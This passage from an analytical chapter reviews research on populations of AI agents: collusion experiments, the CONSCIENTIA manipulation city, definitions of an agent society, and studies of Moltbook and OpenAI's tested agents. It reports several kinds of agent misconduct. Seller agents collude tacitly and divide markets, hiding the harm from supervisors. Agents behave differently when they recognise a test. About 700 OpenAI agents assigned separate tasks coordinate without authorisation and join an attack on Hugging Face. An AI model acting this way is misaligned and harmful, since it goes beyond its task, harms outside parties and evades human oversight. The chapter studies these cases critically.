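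In a controlled test, Rehm varied only when an expulsion law took effect. The law won 8% of votes when the preview named the victim at once and 55% when the removal would happen in a later round. Showing the full program code didn't eliminate the difference, although most voters described the removal in their own words. A preview that lists only immediate effects can make a harsh rule look harmless to human supervisors as well as to agents.

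Groups could also survive without expelling anyone. When the group started with a treasury of 100 units, survival in the hardest setting rose to 27.5%, and in ten of the eleven successful runs all five agents stayed.

### Sellers who stop competing

In a market, cooperation between agents can harm people outside the group. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and the price of their product is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. If each chooses its best quantity given the other's, each sells about 33 units at a price of about 33 and earns about 1,110. If each sells only 25, the price rises to 50 and each earns 1,250, but buyers pay about 50% more per unit. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers reach it without an agreement.

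With two such products, the sellers can also divide the market. If each seller takes one product and sells 50 units at a price of 50, it earns 2,500, compared with about 2,220 when both sellers compete in both products.

Agents seem able to find these arrangements. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues that gave agents competing profit goals in markets where sellers choose quantities, as in the example. The agents colluded tacitly and divided the market without explicit instructions. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Syrnikov and colleagues in which curbing collusion took strict enforcement by an institution.

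But many of these markets had only two sellers and a fixed way of interacting. Collusion is easiest with two sellers, because each can see at once whether the other has cut its price, so the experiments are weak evidence about crowded online marketplaces. They are better evidence about how collusion would look to a supervisor. Each agent does what its owner asked by making money, so someone checking one agent's work would find nothing wrong, and the harm would show only in the prices buyers pay.

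### A city where 100 agents mislead 150

Unlike the sellers, who were not told to collude, some agents in *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) are assigned to deceive. Its simplified New York has 150 "blue" agents, each trying to reach a destination, and 100 "red" agents, which try to persuade the blue agents to pass billboards. The agents can't see who is red. All start from the same small model, Qwen3-4B.

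After a first run, the researchers repeated a cycle ten times. They sorted the records of the agents' behaviour into desirable and undesirable examples, had a larger model write more of each, trained the blue and red agents separately, and ran the city simulation again. The blue agents' success rate in reaching their destinations rose unevenly from 46.0% to 57.3%. In the eighth round, which was the safest, 70.7% of the blue agents still passed at least one billboard.

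Yet blue agents ignored a red agent's immediate suggestion more than 90% of the time. Sinha and colleagues infer that the remaining failures are delayed or indirect. Repetition could also explain much of the gap. An agent that gives in 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%, chance of doing so at least once in twelve independent encounters. The 70.7% also includes agents that passed a billboard without any prompting, so measuring how much of it is due to persuasion would require a run without red agents.

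The red agents were instructed to manipulate and trained to do it better, so the experiment measures how well small models resist assigned deception. It offers little evidence about whether agents would start deceiving on their own, despite the phrase "emergent deception" in the paper's subtitle.

Three language models also scored 200 of the blue agents' journeys. They agreed fairly well on whether an agent had headed purposefully for its destination (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but poorly on whether it had resisted manipulation (0.20). Anyone using a model to find manipulated agents in the logs can therefore expect many disputed cases.

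### What would count as a society

Lee and colleagues use the word "society" more strictly than this chapter has so far. They require four properties:

- **Individualised objectives:** Each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even against the other agents or the platform. Traders who all want profit qualify, because the aim can be identical as long as each pursues it independently.
- **Rules and governance:** A platform sets what agents may do, what they can see and what follows from a violation. Agents that merely run into each other on the open internet don't qualify.
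- **Autonomy:** The agents make the decisions. Conventional trading programs carry out their owners' strategies, so Lee and colleagues would call them a society of firms.
- **Scale and complexity:** Many agents interact over a long time and influence each other. A chatbot with a billion users doesn't qualify, because its conversations never affect one another.

A coding team fails the first test. Its planner, programmer and reviewer do different jobs, but they all work to produce the code, so the smallest unit that acts independently is the whole team. This distinction is sensible, but a coding team can still have group problems. In AgentVerse, some agents behaved destructively even though their task teams had a shared goal.

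Lee and colleagues argue that no valid society of AI agents exists yet. They say that agents in social simulations lack individual objectives and that experimental markets are too small and constrained. Moltbook, a network for AI agents, is large enough, but its public posts don't show how far the agents decide for themselves.

Some of Lee and colleagues' verdicts are debatable. They describe Smallville's agents as sharing cooperative goals, although Sam wanted to be mayor and Isabella wanted to hold a party. They fault the naming game for having only two competing conventions, which is true of the experiments with committed agents, but the main experiment had ten. More importantly, none of the four properties has a threshold. Rehm's fishery has individual objectives and rules that the agents write themselves, but only five members, and it is unclear whether 250 agents in a simulated city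 are enough. "None exists yet" is therefore partly a matter of definition, and they call for researchers to make the properties measurable.

### Do the results hold for deployed agents?

A single laboratory experiment in which two seller agents collude is enough to show that competing agents can collude. Inferring that deployed agents will collude, or how often, requires much more evidence, and four features of the experiments could make that inference unsound.

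The first is the instructions. Experiments that give agents human personas show how the model plays those people, and a purchasing agent with a job description may act differently. Ye and colleagues changed cooperation drastically just by reformatting a persona. A single sentence can have as large an effect. Rehm asked agents fishing a lake to vote on their own removal and added notes such as a reminder of their duty to the community. Between 2.5% and 91% agreed, depending on the note. Several notes had little effect while fish were plentiful but shifted the vote by nearly 90 percentage points when the lake was failing, so a test under easy conditions wouldn't have shown how much they mattered.

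Flint Ashery and colleagues avoided personas, but their prompt asks which action "Player 1" should play. They acknowledge that this makes the model an outside observer forecasting a player's move, but they treat the forecast as the agent's own choice. A model advising a player may choose differently than it would when acting for itself.

A second doubt is that agents playing a well-known game might be reproducing descriptions of such games from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the naming game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what they recalled. Most models identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

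In their 2025 *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that every model they asked answered that it was playing one opponent. If agents repeated their first success, different pairs would get stuck on different letters and the group would never agree. A memorised script also wouldn't lead a group to give up an established letter when a few committed agents arrive. These are good arguments that the models haven't memorised the path the group takes, but they are less decisive about agreement itself, which the prompt rewards.

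What a model has absorbed from textbooks is part of how it behaves, so memory isn't necessarily a flaw in a study of AI agents. It does limit where the result applies. An agent deployed to compare delivery dates may never see anything like a textbook game, so the textbook habit may not appear. Flint Ashery and colleagues avoided the ultimatum game partly for this reason. In informal trials in 2024, most models' responses attributed their choices to the existing literature.

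The third doubt concerns **populations that run on one model**, because real systems often mix a strong model with cheaper ones. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a mixed population with a naming game for 24 agents, eight each from a large, a medium and a small model. Each agent started with a memory full of its own model's label, a meaningless five-letter string. The prompt included no reward and no instruction to agree.

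In all seven model families, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini, the strongest model's label won most often. With only two models, the larger one won 67% to 83% of the time. Among three models of similar size from different families, the results were close to chance, at 39%, 36% and 25%.

Minegishi and colleagues explain this by giving each model a strength, w, which measures how strongly it favours whatever label is most common in its memory:

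growth of a label's share = share × (w × share − average)

The average is the sum of w × share² over all the labels. The researchers estimate w at 3.44 for the large Gemma 4 model, 3.19 for the medium and 2.52 for the small. If each label starts with a third of the population, w × share is 1.15, 1.06 and 0.84, and the average is 1.02, so the large model's label grows fastest and the small model's shrinks. The formula predicts the changes from one round to the next moderately well (a correlation of 0.65), but this isn't an independent test because the researchers estimated w from the same runs.

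Experiments that use only one model can't detect this kind of influence. The tipping points for committed agents may also change in a group that mixes models, where a few agents running on a stronger model might have more influence than their number suggests.

**Recognition of a test** is the condition with the least evidence. Models can often tell what a social experiment is about, and Bose's tests showed that this can change their behaviour, but recognising an experiment is different from recognising a safety test. Barrie and Törnberg's questions, and a similar probe by Bin Tareaf, check whether a model can name a game. A model that can't name the game could still notice that its situation is unlikely, for example when five fishermen write laws in Python. A test will make a system look safer than it is if agents behave better when they notice this, and could make it look more dangerous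 if they treat the situation as a game in which nobody gets hurt. The experiments described here don't show which is more common.

An experiment that supported conclusions about a deployed system would have to meet all four objections:

1. The agents run on the same mix of models as the deployed system, with the same instructions, tools and memory, and have personas only if the deployed agents do.
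2. They act for different owners on realistic work, such as orders and invoices, and in some runs the researchers change the incentives so that the textbook outcome no longer pays.
3. Some groups see signs that they are in an experiment and others don't. Afterwards, in a separate session, the researchers ask the agents what they took the situation to be.
4. The researchers vary the size of the group and the wording of the prompts, and repeat each version many times.
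5. They publish a prediction for the live system and then compare it with that system's logs.

The fifth step is the most important because the first four only make a correct prediction more likely. It is also the hardest for outsiders, since the company that runs the agents usually holds the logs. The company would have to repeat the experiment whenever it changed models, even to a newer version of the same model.

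## Observations of live agent populations

Companies rarely publish the logs of the agents they run, but in 2026 outside researchers were able to study two live populations. One was on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January. The other came from OpenAI's tests, in which each agent had its own task and was not meant to interact with the others. Most Moltbook agents posted without engaging with one another, while some of the OpenAI agents shared notes, divided up work and joined an attack on another company.

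### How a Moltbook account works

Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit. An agent publishes a post in a topic community, known as a submolt, and other agents comment and vote on it. Upvotes add to the author's karma, a running score. People are only supposed to read. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how an agent gets there:

1. A person installs OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on the person's own computer.
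2. The person adds Moltbook as a "skill", a text file of instructions for the agent.
3. The agent registers, and its owner confirms the account by e-mail and with a post on X.
4. OpenClaw then wakes the agent at intervals. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

The text of a post depends on the language model, the personality file written by the agent's owner, and Moltbook's checklist. For example, many agents called their owners "my human", which observers took as a sign of an emerging agent culture. The phrase came from Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

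An owner can also tell the agent at any moment what to post, and to a reader the result looks the same as a post the agent wrote without instruction. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that a security flaw in Moltbook's first days let people post under any agent's name. Moltbook then went offline and reset every agent's login before reopening on 3 February.

Estimates of the number of owners differ. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all of them with exactly one agent, and concluded that nobody was running agents in bulk. But one person can open many X accounts. Of the accounts they counted, 71% had neither a profile picture nor a description, and the median account had no followers, so some may have existed only to confirm an agent.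 Li found four Moltbook accounts that had written 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all on a single day. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests one operator.

### Telling owners from agents by the clock

Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by the rhythm of their posts. An agent that only follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, and an owner who steps in should disturb the pattern. Li's measure is the coefficient of variation:

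CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li classified agents by the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between their posts, treating those below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by people. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours have a CoV of about 0.2. Gaps of 6 minutes, 12 minutes, 3.7 hours and 12 hours have the same 4-hour average but a CoV of about 1.2. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Another 46,000 agents, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

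The method assumes that irregular posting is a sign of a person, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at the 100 most active accounts that were still running in March and found 99 of them irregular. Yet these accounts typically acted every few minutes or faster, and the busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Scripts that work in bursts produce this pattern. (Their count includes comments and Li's doesn't, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.)

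Moltbook also shortened the scheduled interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks. An agent that kept to the schedule throughout, with, for example, ten gaps of four hours followed by thirty of half an hour, would have a CoV of 1.1. Li's method would class it as human-influenced.

Li's main evidence for the method is the shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Among agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that people returned first. But Li also reports that the share of regular agents rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and explains that scheduled agents resumed before people did because they needed no manual set-up. Both figures could be right, since one covers hours and the other days, but the explanations contradict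 each other.

Li traced six themes from the posts that made headlines, in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism or declared hostility to humanity. None of the six started with a clearly regular agent, but the method could classify only four of the six agents that posted first. This is weak evidence, because if 15.3% of agents are regular, four agents picked at random will include no regular one 51% of the time (0.847^4).

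Better evidence is that anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06% after the shutdown. That fits Li's view that people had been driving them, though the joke may simply have lost its novelty. I think the headlines lacked good evidence, but Li hasn't established that people wrote the posts either.

### Rewards, norms and personas

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,335 agents through the first month and found that they responded to rewards and norms, as people do. Agents tended to post more after their most upvoted post. Using a language model, the researchers identified a recurring style of post in 130 of the 189 communities with at least 100 posts. When posts in a fixed format for creating a crypto token spread across the site, agents complained, even in some communities that had received none of them.

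These results are weaker than they sound. Feng and colleagues found 305 complaints, compared with nearly 600,000 token posts, which made up 57% of everything posted that month. Timing could partly explain the result on rewards. An agent's most upvoted post may be an early one because the site was busiest at launch and older posts have had longer to collect votes. Most of the agent's posts would then come after it even if the votes had no effect.

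In other respects the agents were unlike people. Feng and colleagues measured how close in meaning each post and comment was to its author's self-description, and set a threshold that only 5% of random pairings would pass. Just 5.8% of posts and 11% of comments passed it. Commenting was also mostly one-way, and reciprocity, the rate at which pairs of agents commented on each other, was only 2.9%.

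Zerhoudi and colleagues similarly found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their description. This is probably partly because the examples in Moltbook's instructions used only the general community, which received 63% of all posts.

### Do the agents influence one another?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents change in response to one another. They compared each result with what would happen by chance, which makes their tests more informative than before-and-after comparisons.

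One test examined whether votes influence what agents post. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent, found the average meaning of the three best-rated and of the three worst-rated, and checked whether the next ten posts moved towards the best-rated ones. They got almost identical results when they repeated the calculation with randomly shuffled votes, so they found no sign that agents adjust their content to what others like.

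The researchers also tested whether commenting on a post influenced an agent's later posts, by comparing its 20 posts before the comment with its 20 posts after it. The later posts were no closer to the post it had commented on than to randomly chosen posts from the same day. No lasting leaders emerged. Each day a few agents, always fewer than ten, attracted far more attention than the rest, but the group changed from day to day.

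This need not contradict the finding that agents respond to rewards, because Feng and colleagues measured how much agents post, while Li and colleagues measured what they post about. An agent can post more after a success and keep writing about the same things. The studies conflict more directly over Feng and colleagues' finding that posts stray further from an agent's persona after its most popular post. But similarity to the persona fell from 0.509 to 0.476 during an agent's first week, so later posts would probably have strayed further even without the upvotes.

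### Human totals, unlike conversations

The longest study, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), covers 184,909 active agents from the launch to 6 October. It applied methods from research on Reddit and Twitter and found several of the same patterns. Most posts got few comments and a handful got thousands. The rate of new comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, so a ten-hour-old post received them at about a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post.

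These patterns describe the data that remained after De Marzo and colleagues removed posts that spam programs had flooded. The removed posts were only 0.8% of the total but held about half of the stored comments.

A formula that fits human data can also fit agent data for a different reason. In human discussions, threads with long chains of replies tend to be narrow, and wide ones tend to be shallow. Moltbook threads show almost exactly the same inverse relationship between depth and width, but their depth hardly grows. In discussions of 25 comments or more, the longest chain of replies typically had a length of three, and further comments only made the thread wider. A researcher who checked only the formula would wrongly conclude that agents converse as people do.

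| What the researchers measured | Moltbook | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per post (De Marzo and colleagues) | Few for most posts, thousands for some | Similar on Reddit |
| Decline in new comments as a post ages (De Marzo and colleagues) | Roughly inverse to age | Similar on Twitter |
| Upvotes when a discussion is ten times larger (De Marzo and colleagues) | About 6 times as many | About 10 times as many on Reddit |
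| Reciprocal commenting (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | 3.3% | 30% to 60% |
| Authors who comment in their own thread (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | 8.6% | 30% to 40% on Reddit |

Totals and distributions can look similar for agents and people because they measure how much attention each post gets, and any site that puts some posts at the top of a feed will concentrate attention on them. Agents differ greatly from people in reciprocity and in how often authors return, which depend on who answers whom.

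The studies also report different shares of flat threads, in which no comment has a reply, but they count different threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of threads were flat. Their figure includes threads with a single comment, which have to be flat, and their crawl missed some nested replies. De Marzo and colleagues found 13.2%, but only among discussions with at least 25 comments.

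### What the checklist explains

Zerhoudi and colleagues offer a simple explanation for much of this behaviour, which is that agents did what the checklist told them to do. Using archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files, they identified six changes between January and March and compared activity in roughly the week before and after each. Three of the clearest were:

- On 8 February, Moltbook limited how much a new agent could do in its first 24 hours. Average first-day activity fell from 32.9 actions to 4.0.
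- On 14 February, it banned crypto promotion in the general community. Such posts fell there from about 24,000 a day to 4,200, but their share of posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% because there were fewer posts of every kind.
- On 25 February, it added a puzzle that agents had to solve before a post appeared, and relaxed the rules on following others. Posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam nearly doubled.

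These comparisons have no control group, and other things changed in the same weeks, so the size of each effect is uncertain. They still fit the pattern that agents obeyed limits and explicit steps but mostly ignored advice. Commenting was a step in the checklist and upvoting wasn't, which may be why upvotes lag behind discussion. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, including hidden downvotes and the author's standing, but they didn't test the checklist explanation and consider the cause an open question.

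### Task workers who found each other

The second population formed among agents that OpenAI was testing separately in May and June 2026 on timed questions that required figures from public statistics websites. Some of them began recording the questions and their answers on a few small German wikis so that other agents with the same task could prepare. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards, so anything one group passed to the next went through the wiki pages.

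De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied 1,201 usernames from these wikis. They found that agents choosing a page to write on mostly copied whatever was visible. The wiki listed its latest edits, and agents chose a page that filled a fifth of the last 100 lines about a fifth of the time. The number of agents that had already written on the page mattered much less.

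They then simulated agents that follow one rule. With probability 0.26, an agent creates a page, and otherwise it picks one of the last 100 lines at random. The simulated agents have no preferences and no idea what a page is about, yet the results come close to the real ones:

| Agents on a page | Share of real pages | Share of simulated pages |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 21% | 19% |
| At least 10 | 9.7% | 8.4% |
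| At least 20 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| At least 40 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Writing on a page returns it to the top of the list, where the next agent is more likely to pick it, so a few pages end up crowded. A similar model reproduced the agents' usernames, which they assembled from only 256 distinct pieces, such as "Agent", "Helper" and "Scout". Uneven totals like those on Moltbook can therefore arise without social motives. The study's main weakness is that nobody logged what the agents read, so the researchers inferred copying from what was on display when each agent wrote.

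Copying on the wikis is compatible with the lack of influence on Moltbook, because an agent may follow whatever is in its prompt and be unaffected once that text is gone. The wiki agents copied mostly from the page in front of them and from the latest entries, and older material had little effect. On Moltbook, Li and colleagues looked for a lasting change over an agent's next 20 posts. Unlike most Moltbook agents, the wiki agents also had a practical use for each other's notes.

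A more serious case followed in July. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how one agent sent hundreds of assignments and the recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. METR's investigators had six days on site and an incomplete record, and OpenAI set the scope. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents. Those agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

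### Why the builders' purpose is a poor guide

Guo and colleagues classify these systems by the purpose they were built for. By that standard, Moltbook would be an AI agent society and OpenAI's tests would be many separate task systems. Moltbook attracted a large population, but its members seldom answered each other, and over half of the first month's posts served to create a token. Some of OpenAI's agents formed an organisation with a coordinator and delegated tasks, although nobody had set them up as a team and their shared aim was not the task they had been assigned.

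Lee and colleagues' test of autonomy, one of their four properties of a society, doesn't settle either case. It is hard to know how much the agents on Moltbook decided, and the July agents clearly made many decisions but were not there to pursue their own interests.

The label is also a poor basis for choosing safety checks. An operator who thinks of agents as separate workers will check each one's result, and a human reviewer who reads one run at a time could easily miss work spread over hundreds of runs. A more useful test is whether agents can read each other's writing, because if they can, the operator has a population to supervise, whatever the original plan.

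### What observation can and cannot establish

Observation can establish that a behavior happens. It has been clear since July that agents with separate tasks can coordinate in the hundreds. Laboratory experiments on groups of agents couldn't have established this as firmly, because critics can always object that the researchers set up the situation.

Learning from observation how often something happens is much harder. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiment. If that means between 20,000 and 100,000, 1% to 6% of them joined the exchange. But another company would want to know how many experiments like this one lead to any contact between agents, and it can't work that out from a single case. People also investigate the cases that cause trouble, so an experiment in which agents met and did nothing notable would probably go unreported.

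Rates from Moltbook have a similar problem because most come from its opening weeks. The number of active agents peaked at about 124,000 a week during the launch and has since fallen by more than 90%. Some early patterns also changed, including the exact shape of the distribution of comments. All the agents in the eight-month study run on OpenClaw and follow one site's instructions, so their low reciprocity may not be typical of agents elsewhere.

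Causes are also hard to establish, because several explanations usually fit the same record. Pages could be crowded because agents copied one another or because they judged those pages useful, and a burst of posts could come from an owner, a script or a new schedule. METR's analysis covers only agents that took part in the exchange, so it can't show what distinguished them from the agents that kept to themselves. Rule changes, like those on Moltbook, give better evidence about causes, and an experiment that applied a new rule to a random half of the agents would give stronger evidence still.

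OpenClaw could remove some of this uncertainty by recording with each post whether the agent's schedule or a message had started it. Researchers would then not have to guess from the timing whether an owner had stepped in. Owners could still falsify the record, since the software runs on their machines, but that would take more effort than typing an instruction does now.
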